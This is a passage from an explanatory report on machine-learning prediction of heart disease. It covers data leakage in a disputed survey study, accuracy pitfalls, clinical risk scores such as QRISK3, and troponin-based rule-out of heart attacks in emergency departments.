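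Eltawil and colleagues reached only 92% with nearest neighbours when they copied the original procedure, and they do not explain the seven-point shortfall. Logistic regression lost the most when the test was corrected, 17 points, although it has one weight per predictor and cannot memorise individual patients. Much of the fall therefore probably comes from the altered test set, with its artificial patients, missing hard cases and 59% prevalence. Eltawil and colleagues mainly stress near-copies, which explain the particular success of nearest neighbours better than the high scores overall.

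### What the authors conceded

Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2026) responded two days later in *Reply to Eltawil et al*, writing that the near-perfect nearest-neighbour results "should not be retained as valid" and were an artefact of the original pipeline. They described the fault partly as ambiguous wording, which had let readers infer that they rebalanced the data before the split. The class counts show that they almost certainly did. The 70% of the file meant for training held about 197,500 healthy people, so balancing that part alone would have produced about 197,500 ill rows, but the original paper reports 276,559.

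They then repeated the analysis, splitting the data first and leaving the test set at its natural prevalence. The new results cover six of the seven models, all but the support vector machine, and include the original AUCs for comparison.

| Model | Original AUC | Corrected AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.990 | 0.815 | 85% | 47% | 26% | 0.34 |
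| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.808 | 79% | 61% | 22% | 0.33 |
| Neural network | 0.950 | 0.803 | 76% | 69% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.790 | 71% | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.901 | 0.770 | 66% | 77% | 16% | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 0.714 | 80% | 46% | 20% | 0.27 |

AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it allows a fairer comparison between the two tests than accuracy does. AUC fell by 0.13 for naive Bayes and 0.15 for logistic regression, the simplest models, but by 0.28 for nearest neighbours. The larger drop fits the idea that near-copies gave nearest neighbours an advantage beyond the one every model had.

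### Accuracy when few people are ill

The corrected accuracy of 80% is lower than the 91.9% a program would score by calling everyone healthy, since 282,136 of the 306,939 respondents had no heart disease. None of the corrected models in either table reaches 91.9%. The same problem affects the older studies that Iacobescu and colleagues set out to beat. The best accuracy among those studies, 91.57%, came from the 2020 edition of the survey, in which calling everyone healthy would score about 91%.

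The F1 score, in the last column, combines two measures that accuracy hides:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, and it leaves out the healthy people the model correctly does not flag, who account for most of the accuracy. For the nearest-neighbours model, the rounded figures give 2 × 0.20 × 0.46 / 0.66, or 0.28, and the published value is 0.27. A program that flagged nobody would score 0, and one that flagged everybody would score 0.15.

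Of 1,000 respondents, 81 have heart disease. The corrected nearest-neighbour model finds 37 of them, misses 44, and wrongly flags about 149 healthy people. Logistic regression is less accurate, at 71%, and wrongly flags 272 healthy people, but it finds 60 of the 81. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one ill person, logistic regression is the better choice, with a net benefit of about 0.030 compared with 0.021 for nearest neighbours.

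Sensitivity, PPV, F1 and AUC all reveal when a program calls everyone healthy, but none of them reveals leakage. The 2024 paper reported sensitivity, specificity, precision (another name for PPV) and F1. All four were 0.99 for nearest neighbours because the researchers calculated them on the same contaminated test set. Eltawil and colleagues compared their versions by accuracy alone, which shows that the original score was wrong but gives little indication of how good the corrected models are.

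### Was k = 2 a warning sign?

Eltawil and colleagues regard the choice of two neighbours (k = 2) as a warning sign. They would expect a larger k to work better in a dataset of more than 300,000 people, because two people may be unusual by chance. An automated search chose k = 2 by comparing scores, and near-copies in the data would make a very small k look best.

Iacobescu and colleagues reply that no theory requires k to be greater than one, and that the best k depends on how the ill people are distributed across the predictors as well as on sample size. They also argue that if k = 2 had succeeded because of near-copies, it would still have scored implausibly high in the corrected analysis, where it scored only 0.714. This argument fails because the corrected analysis removes the near-copies, so a score inflated by leakage should fall to a modest level. They kept the original settings when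 they re-estimated the models and give no results for other values of k, so their claim that very small neighbourhoods suit this survey is untested.

They are right that a small k does not prove leakage. Eltawil and colleagues claimed only that an odd setting combined with a huge gain in accuracy is a reason to check the pipeline, and in this case the check would have found the error.

The sides also disagree about whether the correction changes how the algorithms compare. Iacobescu and colleagues say the comparison remains stable, and the table supports this for five of the models, which keep the same order by AUC: gradient boosting, random forest, the neural network, logistic regression and naive Bayes. But nearest neighbours, the paper's main recommendation, falls from a near-tie for first place to last. The differences between the other models also shrink. After the correction, gradient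 boosting leads logistic regression by 0.025, a small gain for a much more complicated model.

In a smaller dispute, Eltawil and colleagues thought the neural network's loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, was an unusual choice for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Iacobescu and colleagues tried the standard alternative and found essentially the same results, so this choice did not distort the comparison.

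### A label that respondents supplied

Splitting the data correctly does not fix errors in the labels. No doctor examined the respondents for the survey. *Explainable Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, which uses the 2020 edition, defines a positive case as someone who had ever been diagnosed with cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack. People with undiagnosed disease are therefore labeled healthy, even though an early-detection tool is supposed to find them.

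Some predictors may also be consequences of the diagnosis. The survey asks how recently people had a medical checkup and how they rate their general health. Someone who has had a heart attack is likely to see doctors more often and feel less well. Iacobescu and colleagues listed checkups among the most influential factors. The corrected AUC of 0.815 measures how well questionnaire answers separate people who report heart disease from those who do not. It is not evidence that the model would recognise the disease before a doctor does.

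### How common leakage is

Errors of this type are widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reviews from 17 fields that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it cannot show how common they are overall. Among those reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to 21 of 24 in a medical review by Vandewiele and colleagues. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Vandewiele and colleagues showed that applying SMOTE before the split inflates scores on data about childbirth.

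Newer reviews of single diseases show the same pattern. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 119 tests of models that diagnose schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity, and found leakage in 74. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Those figures come from different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a more direct comparison, on a single set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when researchers split the data by image slice, which put slices from the same person in both the training and test data, and 66% when they split it by person.

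*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies at low risk of leakage. These ratings rely on what the researchers reported, and the BRFSS dispute shows how much a judgment about leakage can depend on one sentence in a methods section.

The kinds of leakage also differ in how much they inflate scores. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Scaling the predictors before the split, which textbooks warn against and the 2024 heart paper also did, made no measurable difference. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.04 on average. On the 777 imbalanced datasets, blending patients with SMOTE before the split inflated scores about as much as copying them did. When Roth put copies of test rows into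 the training data, scores rose most for nearest neighbours and single decision trees, and least for logistic regression and naive Bayes.

Roth's results also suggest that the heart survey was an extreme case. Inflation from copying patients fell from 0.25 at 50 patients to 0.07 at 2,000, so memorisation alone should have caused little inflation in a file of 300,000. This is another reason to attribute much of the original score to the altered test set.

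### Heartbeats from the same patient

Leakage can occur without artificial patients, as research on heart rhythm shows. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database is a standard collection of 48 ECG recordings in which experts have labelled about 109,000 heartbeats. A program has to classify each beat as normal or as one of several abnormal types. If researchers assign the beats to training and test sets at random, beats from the same person end up in both sets. Beats from the same heart look much alike, so the model can learn what each patient's beats look like instead of what distinguishes an abnormal beat in general.

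*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one neural network design under both arrangements. The table shows the share of two rare types of beat that the network recognised.

| Type of beat | Share of all beats | Beats split at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (an early beat that starts in the upper part of the heart) | 2.5% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion (a normal beat merged with one from the lower chambers) | 0.7% | 87.5% | 0.5% |

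A clinic would use the network on patients who were not in its training data, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. There, the network missed more than 90% of the supraventricular beats and nearly all of the fusion beats.

Accuracy is again misleading here, because 83% of the beats in the collection are normal. Li and colleagues' own system, which combines a language model with tools for measuring ECGs, classified 95% of beats correctly when no patient appeared in both the training and test data. Labelling every beat in that test as normal would have been about 88% accurate. The system recognised 93% of the abnormal beats that start in the lower chambers, but only 32% of the supraventricular beats and 4% of the fusion beats. It labelled 354 of the 388 fusion beats as normal.

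A test on separate patients from the same collection is still not external. When Li and colleagues trained their system on MIT-BIH and tested it on three other collections, accuracy was 93% on one and 55% on the other two. The collections differ in recording equipment and mix of beat types, and the two simpler models they tried also performed unevenly across the collections.

Researchers can prevent the same patient from appearing in both training and test data only if they know which recordings belong to the same person. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare condition in which the heart has an extra electrical pathway, used one large ECG collection without patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat every recording as a different patient. They searched the recordings of patients with the condition for near-duplicates and ruled out that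 form of leakage, but they could not rule out that the same person had returned for another ECG years later.

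## Risk scores from health records: what hundreds of predictors add

A family doctor's records hold years of measurements, diagnoses and prescriptions, which makes them a better basis for predicting heart disease than a single telephone survey. Doctors already use risk scores that need only a handful of predictors or, in England, about two dozen. Machine-learning researchers have tried to improve on these scores, often by adding many more predictors. The gains so far are modest, and much of the apparent advantage comes from how researchers set up the comparisons.

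### The scores doctors already use

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built England's standard score from the records of 7.89 million people at 981 general practices and tested it on 2.67 million people at 328 others. QRISK3 combines age, sex, ethnic group, neighbourhood deprivation, smoking, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure with a list of conditions and drugs, such as diabetes, kidney disease, migraine and steroid tablets. It is a Cox model, a type of regression that predicts the time until an event:

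ten-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

S₀ is the share of people with reference values on every predictor who stay free of disease for ten years. The x values describe the patient, and the b values are the weights. For lupus, an autoimmune disease, exp(b) is 2.15 in women of average age. A woman of that age whose risk would be 5% without lupus has a risk of 1 − 0.95^2.15, or 10.4%, with it.

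That would take her ten-year risk past 10%, the threshold at which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the English health service, recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Doctors may also consider statins for people below the threshold. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, reported that when NICE proposed this flexibility, it estimated that statins would spare about 20 in every 1,000 people with a 5% risk from heart disease or a stroke.

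Europe and the United States have their own scores.

| | QRISK3 | SCORE2 | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in | England | Europe | United States |
| Ages | 25–84 | 40–69 | 30–79 |
| Predictors | About two dozen, including conditions and drugs | Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol | Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, kidney function, current drugs |
| Estimates the ten-year risk of | Coronary heart disease, stroke from a blocked vessel, or mini-stroke | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death |
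| Thresholds | Statin recommended from 10% | 2021 guidelines: consider drugs from 2.5% under age 50 and from 5% at 50–69 | 2026 risk groups: low under 3%, borderline 3–5%, intermediate 5–10%, high from 10% |

The American groups are those listed in *Clinician Tool*, an unofficial summary for doctors, and they apply to the version of PREVENT that leaves out heart failure. SCORE2 has four versions, for countries with low, moderate, high and very high rates of disease.

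A 10% risk means something different on QRISK3 than on SCORE2. Angina, the chest pain of coronary disease, made up 42% of the events in the QRISK3 data, and mini-strokes made up 14%. SCORE2 counts neither, so the same person will usually get a lower risk from it.

### What 473 predictors added in UK Biobank

*Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?*, a 2017 study of 378,256 British patients, made an early claim that machine learning predicts cardiovascular risk better than an American score. The score was at a disadvantage because it was built on a different population.

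Alaa, Bolton and colleagues (2019) made a more informative comparison in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction using automated machine learning*. They used data from UK Biobank, which recruited volunteers at 22 centres from 2006 to 2010. Of the 423,604 participants without cardiovascular disease at the start, 4,801 developed it within five years. The team's program, AutoPrognosis, searches thousands of combinations of algorithms and settings and blends the best ones. The team gave AutoPrognosis and a Cox model either seven familiar predictors (age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes and body mass index) or all 473 available ones, and compared both models with the Framingham score, an older American formula.

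| AUC | 7 predictors | 473 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham score, as published | 0.724 | |
| Cox model fitted to UK Biobank | 0.734 | 0.758 |
| AutoPrognosis | 0.744 | 0.774 |

The best model beat the Framingham score by 0.050. Refitting the same seven predictors to British data accounts for 0.010 of that, and adding 466 predictors to the Cox model accounts for another 0.024. The remaining 0.016 comes from the more complicated algorithm. Alaa and colleagues concluded that adding information had helped more than using a more complex model. UK Biobank had not yet released its cholesterol measurements, so none of these models could use cholesterol, one of the best-known predictors.

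The evidence on calibration is weaker. At a threshold of 7.5%, AutoPrognosis flagged 3,357 of the people who fell ill, 368 more than Framingham, and raised the share of flagged people who fell ill (the PPV) from 1.5% to 2.6%. But if a model is well calibrated, at least 7.5% of the people above a 7.5% threshold should fall ill in the period it covers. A rate of 2.6% over five years looks too low even if the threshold refers to ten-year risk. The study's only calibration figure is a Brier score of 0.0121. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Assigning everyone the average five-year risk of 1.1% would score 0.0112.

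### Pooling the challengers

*Machine learning based prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies that predicted disease five to ten years ahead in people without it. It pooled 32 machine-learning models and 26 conventional ones from 20 of the studies.

| Type of model | Number | Pooled AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6 | 0.865 | 0.812–0.917 |
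| Deep learning | 6 | 0.847 | 0.766–0.927 |
| All machine learning | 32 | 0.815 | 0.787–0.842 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 0.796 | 0.750–0.842 |
| Cox models | 6 | 0.787 | 0.740–0.834 |
| QRISK | 3 | 0.780 | 0.699–0.860 |
| Conventional, without logistic regression | 19 | 0.765 | 0.734–0.796 |

The main difference in AUC is 0.050, with 0.815 for machine learning against 0.765 for conventional models. The conventional figure excludes logistic regression, which Liu and colleagues considered not comparable with the established risk scores. Against logistic regression alone, the lead shrinks to 0.019. The conventional group also includes published formulas from other countries, whereas researchers had usually trained the machine-learning models on the same data source they tested them on. The UK Biobank results show that training on the same source can add 0.010 to the AUC even when the predictors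 are identical. When a study reported several versions of a model, Liu and colleagues kept the one with the best AUC.

Heterogeneity is a bigger problem. I², the estimated share of variation between results that reflects real differences instead of chance, was about 99% for nearly every group. The width of the interval around a pooled AUC therefore depends almost entirely on how much the models differ from one another. The interval for all 32 machine-learning models implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 between their AUCs, which is larger than the gap the review was meant to measure.

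Some of the variation comes from the choice of patients. A wide age range raises the AUC because an 80-year-old is easy to rank as higher risk than a 30-year-old. In its original test, QRISK3 reached an AUC of 0.88 among women aged 25 to 84. *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.747 among women aged 40 and over, though it also used a broader definition of disease.

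Only three of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis tested their models on patients from other places, and one of those also used patients from a later period. Seven reported nothing about calibration, and the rest measured it in too many different ways for the results to be pooled. Liu and colleagues found no study of clinical use or cost-effectiveness and knew of no model in use.

### How many patients a predictor needs

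Feature overload means giving a model more predictors than the number of patients, or the clinic's ability to collect them, can support. Richard Riley, a statistician at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues proposed a formula for the statistical part of the problem:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the minimum number of patients and p is the number of predictor parameters, the weights the model must estimate. One predictor can need several. QRISK3's nine ethnic groups take eight weights, and its five smoking levels take four. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model is expected to explain, measured on the Cox–Snell scale. S is the shrinkage factor, and S = 0.9 means that the estimated effects should be about 10% weaker in new patients than in the training patients.

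If S is 0.9 and R² is 0.1, then R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178. Multiplying by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.01178, so the model needs 1 / 0.01178, or about 85, patients per parameter. A model with 20 parameters needs about 1,700 patients, and one with 400 needs about 34,000. Riley's framework includes further checks, such as whether the sample is large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, and researchers should use the largest sample size that any of the checks requires.

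Rare outcomes raise the required sample size, because the Cox–Snell R² cannot get near 1 when few people fall ill. In the UK Biobank study, where 1.1% of people fell ill within five years, its maximum is about 0.12. If a model achieves 15% of that maximum, it needs about 510 people per parameter, or about 241,000 for 473 predictors with one weight each. Alaa and colleagues trained on about 381,000 people at a time, so their study meets the requirement.

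Few studies are that large. *Pitfalls in Developing Machine Learning Models for Predicting Cardiovascular Diseases* (2024) draws on a systematic review of 486 AI models from 79 articles, carried out by the same team at China Medical University. The median number of predictors was 21 and the median number of patients was 4,466. At 85 patients per parameter, that is enough for about 52 parameters, so a typical study may have enough patients. But the largest predictor set had 52,000 variables and would need 4.4 million patients, more than the 3.66 million in the largest study in the review.

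Flexible algorithms may need more patients than the formula gives, because the formula was designed for regression. A neural network with 20 predictors and a single layer of 50 units has 1,101 weights. A random forest can use a new predictor and a new cut-off at every branch. Researchers limit this flexibility with penalties and other constraints, so putting 1,101 into the formula would overstate the number of patients needed. The regression figure is best treated as a minimum.

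Simpler methods can fail too. When Alaa and colleagues fitted the Cox model to all 473 variables without selecting among them, its AUC fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.632 for men and 0.665 for women using age alone. The Cox model in the table above reached 0.758 only because the team first used LASSO, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero.

### What the records leave out

A clinic also needs to have the predictors on record. Even for QRISK3's short list, only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men in the development data had all four of smoking status, blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol ratio recorded. Complete records quickly become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If a practice had each input on file for 90% of its patients, and the gaps were independent, 12% of patients would have all the inputs for a 20-input model, but only about 3 in 100,000 would have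 them all for a 100-input model. Real gaps cluster in people who rarely see a doctor, which makes the figures less extreme but means that patients with incomplete records differ from the others.

Researchers fill such gaps by imputation, which estimates a missing value from the patient's other data. Alaa and colleagues accepted variables that were missing for up to 85% of participants. *Pitfalls in Developing Machine Learning Models for Predicting Cardiovascular Diseases* counts the ability to handle missing data as an advantage of machine learning, and cites their AUC of 0.774 against 0.724 for Framingham as an example. The example doesn't support the claim, because the team used the same imputation method, missForest, for the Framingham score and the Cox models. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues also used imputation for QRISK3, a conventional regression. Some algorithms can accept missing values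 directly, but 11 of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues still filled them in with standard methods.

Hospitals and general practices also code the same event differently. About a quarter of the cardiovascular events in the QRISK3 development data appeared only in the general practice record, not in hospital or death records. Alaa and colleagues took their outcomes from hospital data, where many of those events would be missing, and they counted vascular dementia and heart failure, which QRISK3 does not. The Chinese team's review found 19 definitions of cardiovascular disease. A model moved between such settings may predict a slightly different outcome from the one its new users expect.

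Collecting the data also takes time. UK Biobank participants answered long touchscreen questionnaires and gave blood and urine samples. The model's most important predictors for women included ankle width, and its top 20 for men included the electrical resistance of the left arm. A family doctor has only minutes with each patient to collect such data. Liu and colleagues marked down four models for needing too many laboratory markers to be practical.

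Some of the extra predictors are easy to collect, however. Usual walking pace, which a receptionist could ask about, ranked third for both sexes in UK Biobank, behind age and smoking. The 369 questionnaire variables alone gave a higher AUC than the 104 from laboratory tests and physical measurements.

### What remains once age, sex and blood pressure are in

Many predictors carry overlapping information. Older people have higher blood pressure, more diagnoses and more prescriptions, so a model that includes age already has part of the information in those other entries.

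Adding predictors to an established risk score can leave its ranking of patients almost unchanged. QRISK3 added migraine, steroids, lupus, severe mental illness and other factors to QRISK2. The C statistic (a version of the AUC that allows for incomplete follow-up) rose from 0.879 to 0.880 for women and stayed at 0.858 for men. The new factors also moved few people across the 10% risk threshold. Without blood pressure variability, they moved 10,948 people below it and 11,554 above it, together less than 1% of the test group. Those who moved up had an observed risk of 12.2%, so the change was correct for them as a group. Those who moved down had an observed risk of 10.3%, so on average they still belonged above the threshold.

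A predictor can be useful even if adding it leaves the C statistic unchanged. Lupus doubles a woman's risk, but about one woman in 1,000 has it, so it can hardly affect a ranking of millions. For the woman who has it, the score rises from 5% to 10.4%. This is a good reason to add a few well-chosen predictors, but not to add hundreds in the hope that an algorithm will find something.

The strongest result for machine learning in UK Biobank came from the 17,908 participants with diabetes. In this group, the Framingham score had an AUC of 0.578, little better than guessing, while AutoPrognosis reached 0.713. The most important predictor after age was albumin in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Alaa and colleagues did not report results for a Cox model with the same variable in this group, so the gain may come more from the urine test than from the algorithm.

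Repeating a familiar measurement can also add information. *Pitfalls in Developing Machine Learning Models for Predicting Cardiovascular Diseases* describes a study of 80,964 people in which the hazard ratio for blood pressure rose from 1.22 with a single reading to 1.39 with several. A single reading is a noisy measure of a person's usual blood pressure. A different kind of measurement can add information too. In December 2026, the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* announced the approval of a program that predicts heart attack risk up to a decade ahead. It analyses CT scans of the heart, which provide information that a general practice record does not contain.

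### Same overall score, different risk for the same person

Two models can rank a population by risk equally well and still give the same patient different risk estimates. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens (*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*). They used three quarters of the records of 3.66 million people at 391 English general practices to build models and the rest to test them. They compared 19 models, 12 of them from machine-learning families, and gave all but the Framingham score the same predictors as QRISK3. Some of the families used the same algorithm from different software packages, because a researcher's choice of package is fairly arbitrary.

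The models had nearly the same C statistic, about 0.87. Li and colleagues then looked at patients whose QRISK3 risk was between 9.5% and 10.5%, around the English threshold for a statin.

| Model | Risk given to the same patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Caret package) | 2.2–5.8% |
| Neural network (Caret) | 2.4–7.2% |
| Random forest (Caret) | 2.9–9.2% |
| Random forest (Sklearn package) | 3.1–9.3% |

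At a threshold of 7.5%, QRISK3 classified 223,815 of the test patients as high-risk. Using another model would move 57.8% of them, about 129,000 people, below the threshold and 13.6% of the 691,664 low-risk patients above it.

All four ranges in the table lie below 10%, which points to a systematic error as well as disagreement. The error comes from censoring, when a patient leaves the data before the ten years are up, for example by moving to another practice. Only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million people either had full ten-year follow-up or developed the disease first. Many standard machine-learning programs treat the others as healthy at ten years, although their outcomes are unknown, so the predicted risks are too low. Survival models such as QRISK3 count each patient only for the time under observation.

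Much of the 57.8% figure therefore comes from using the wrong type of model for a ten-year risk, and survival versions of the same algorithms exist. But censoring doesn't explain all of it. When Li and colleagues removed the censored patients, the size of the predicted risks changed but their variability did not.

Other studies found disagreement between models that share QRISK3's basic method. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compared QRISK3 with a version that allows for differences between general practices. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5% to 10.5% had risks of about 7.6% to 13.3% in the second model. The choice of model often changed the advice for patients near the 10% threshold. The second model moved 19.7% of patients with a QRISK3 risk of 8.5% to 9.5% above the threshold, and 24.4% of those with a risk of 10.5% to 11.5% below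 it. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found a wider range for women with a QRISK2 risk of 9% to 10%, whose risks were between 4.4% and 16.5% under the most different of five alternative models.

When two models disagree about a patient's risk, how much it matters depends on the size of the disagreement. A doctor who sets the treatment threshold at 10% considers treating and not treating about equally good for a patient whose risk is exactly 10%. If one model gives a patient 9.5% and another 10.5%, relying on the wrong one does little harm. If they give 4% and 16%, one of them would lead to a clearly worse decision, and the patient cannot tell which.

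Whether an individual has one true risk is also disputed. Models with different predictors can both be well calibrated and still disagree, because each estimates the average outcome in a different group of similar people. But most of the models in the 2020 study used the same predictors. They were all estimating the share of people with those characteristics who fall ill, so where their estimates differ, at least one is wrong.

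Li and colleagues want researchers to check consistency between models before doctors use them, much as manufacturers check that a blood pressure device gives the same reading twice. Such a check can give a useful warning, but agreement alone would not show that a risk is correct, since several models can share the same mistake. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to calculate and present the uncertainty around one person's estimate. A doctor who saw "10%, probably between 7% and 13%" would at least know that the patient's risk could be on either side of the threshold.

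### How reviewers judge the models

Reviewers usually assess prediction studies with PROBAST, the Prediction Model Risk of Bias Assessment Tool. Its questions cover four areas: who took part, how researchers measured the predictors, how they defined the outcome, and how they analyzed the data. A serious flaw in any area puts the model at high risk of bias, meaning its reported performance is probably misleading. Reviewers also judge applicability, which is how well the patients and predictors match the intended use. A 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, covers both regression and AI models. Reviewers use it to rate the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its testing, since a poorly developed model can still be tested fairly.

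The Chinese team applied the original PROBAST to its 486 AI models and rated all of them at high risk of bias. The main reason was the analysis, particularly how studies handled competing risks. A person who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack, but most studies ignored this or did not mention it. The team asked whether the criteria were too harsh for AI. Because every model got the same rating, the ratings cannot help anyone choose between them. Liu and colleagues rated about a third of the machine-learning models in their smaller, more carefully selected set at high risk.

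The two reviews also differ on external validation, because the Chinese team counted only tests run by people who had not built the model. It found none in its 79 articles, which included 106 tests on outside data run by the models' own developers. The meta-analysis found three studies with external tests. For 212 of the 486 models the Chinese team reviewed, the articles gave no code, formula or settings, so outsiders could not have tested them. The team scored all the models on whether an independent test would be feasible and worthwhile, and recommended ten.

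### Have matters improved?

Newer reviews describe the same gap. Liu, Krentz and colleagues conclude in *Opportunities and Challenges of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Primary Prevention* (2025) that machine learning predicts better than conventional models, but they list the absence of rigorous external validation among the barriers to its use. The 2026 review by Parizad and colleagues also included few external tests.

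Individual studies have improved more. In their 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues used survival versions of the algorithms, reported calibration and checked the sample size with Riley's framework. They trained the models on records from English practices outside London and tested them on held-back records from the same practices, then on 117,421 records from London, where more patients belong to ethnic minorities. These are the AUCs for models using QRISK3's predictors.

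| Model | Men, outside London | Men, London | Women, outside London | Women, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| Random survival forest | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 0.732 | 0.708 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| DeepHit (a neural network) | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.766 |

Outside London, the random survival forest beat Cox regression by 0.011 for men and 0.013 for women. In London, it trailed by 0.019 for men and 0.036 for women. The abstract emphasises the first result and concludes that machine learning outperforms conventional approaches, but the second matters more to a health service choosing a tool. The internal test may also have overstated the performance of the flexible models, because one person could contribute records from several years and a random split could put them in both the training and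 test sets. London is still a limited test of how well the models transfer, because its practices use the same record system and belong to the same database.

Adding predictors helped a little in this study, but the most useful addition was the existing QRISK3 score. When Liu and colleagues gave the models this score as an input, the forest's AUC outside London rose to 0.738 for men and 0.778 for women. In London, Cox regression still had the higher AUC, at 0.725 for men and 0.769 for women.

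### Risks that change after the model is built

Calibration also drifts over the years. As fewer people smoke and treatment improves, a model can start to overestimate risk with little change in its AUC. The QRISK2 team therefore recalibrated their score every year with newer data on smoking, weight and disease rates.

A score can also be inaccurate from the start. In the original test of QRISK3, the average predicted risk was 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues still considered it well calibrated because predictions closely matched outcomes within each tenth of the population.

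QR4, the proposed successor to QRISK3, adds conditions such as chronic lung disease, several cancers and, for women, complications of pregnancy. According to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, switching from QRISK3 to QR4 moves 84,700 people, or 2.6% of the English test group, across the 10% threshold, 81,146 of them downward. Switching to QR4 from Model A, another model in the same study, moves only 0.52%. Most of the change therefore seems to come from newer data and methods, and little from the added conditions.

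Few machine-learning studies have looked at drift. Among the 21 in the 2024 meta-analysis, only *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* tested its models on a later period, using the records of about a million British patients. A model with hundreds of inputs is also harder to update regularly, because its predictions can shift when a laboratory changes how it reports one test or practices change how they code one diagnosis. Even the simpler QR4 has not replaced QRISK3. According to Liu and colleagues, QR4's code was unavailable in January 2026 and British guidelines had not adopted it.

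## Ruling out a heart attack in the emergency department

An emergency doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain has far less room for error than a family doctor using a ten-year risk score. A heart attack (myocardial infarction) happens when part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood, and a patient sent home with one may die, or lose muscle that prompt treatment would have saved. Yet most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 10,286 patients with suspected heart attacks from seven research cohorts, and only 13% had one.

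Doctors first check the patient's ECG. If it shows ST elevation, a raised stretch of the trace after each heartbeat's main spike, the patient probably has a blocked artery and goes straight to a catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist reopens the vessel. Doctors call this kind of heart attack an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI. For most other patients, the decision depends on troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Troponin levels take hours to rise, so a low reading soon after the pain starts does not rule out a heart attack.

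Modern tests measure troponin so finely that hospitals can already clear many people without machine learning. One common rule clears a patient after a single test if the level is below 5 nanograms per litre, the pain began more than three hours earlier and the ECG shows no sign of poor blood supply. This rule cleared 27% of patients in the pooled cohorts, with an NPV of 99.7%. Other patients wait for a second test, often one to three hours later. *Rapid Acute Coronary Syndrome Evaluation Over One Hour With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2024), a randomised trial, compared a one-hour with a three-hour protocol in 32,609 patients at nine US emergency departments. The Trainee Emergency Research Network's *Acute coronary syndrome rule-out strategies in the emergency department* (2025) examines the strategies that British hospitals use.

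A high troponin level is harder to interpret. In a type 1 heart attack, a clot forms on a diseased artery wall. In a type 2 heart attack, another problem, such as a racing heartbeat or severe anaemia, leaves the heart muscle short of oxygen. Troponin can also rise without an oxygen shortage. Of 6,239 patients who arrived at ten Scottish hospitals with raised troponin, 50% had a type 1 heart attack or a closely related problem with a stent, 13% had a type 2 attack and 38% had other heart damage. A doctor who called every raised level a heart attack would be right 50% of the time if only the first group counts, 62% if type 2 attacks also count, and 100% if any heart damage counts.

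### Where the 99% standard comes from

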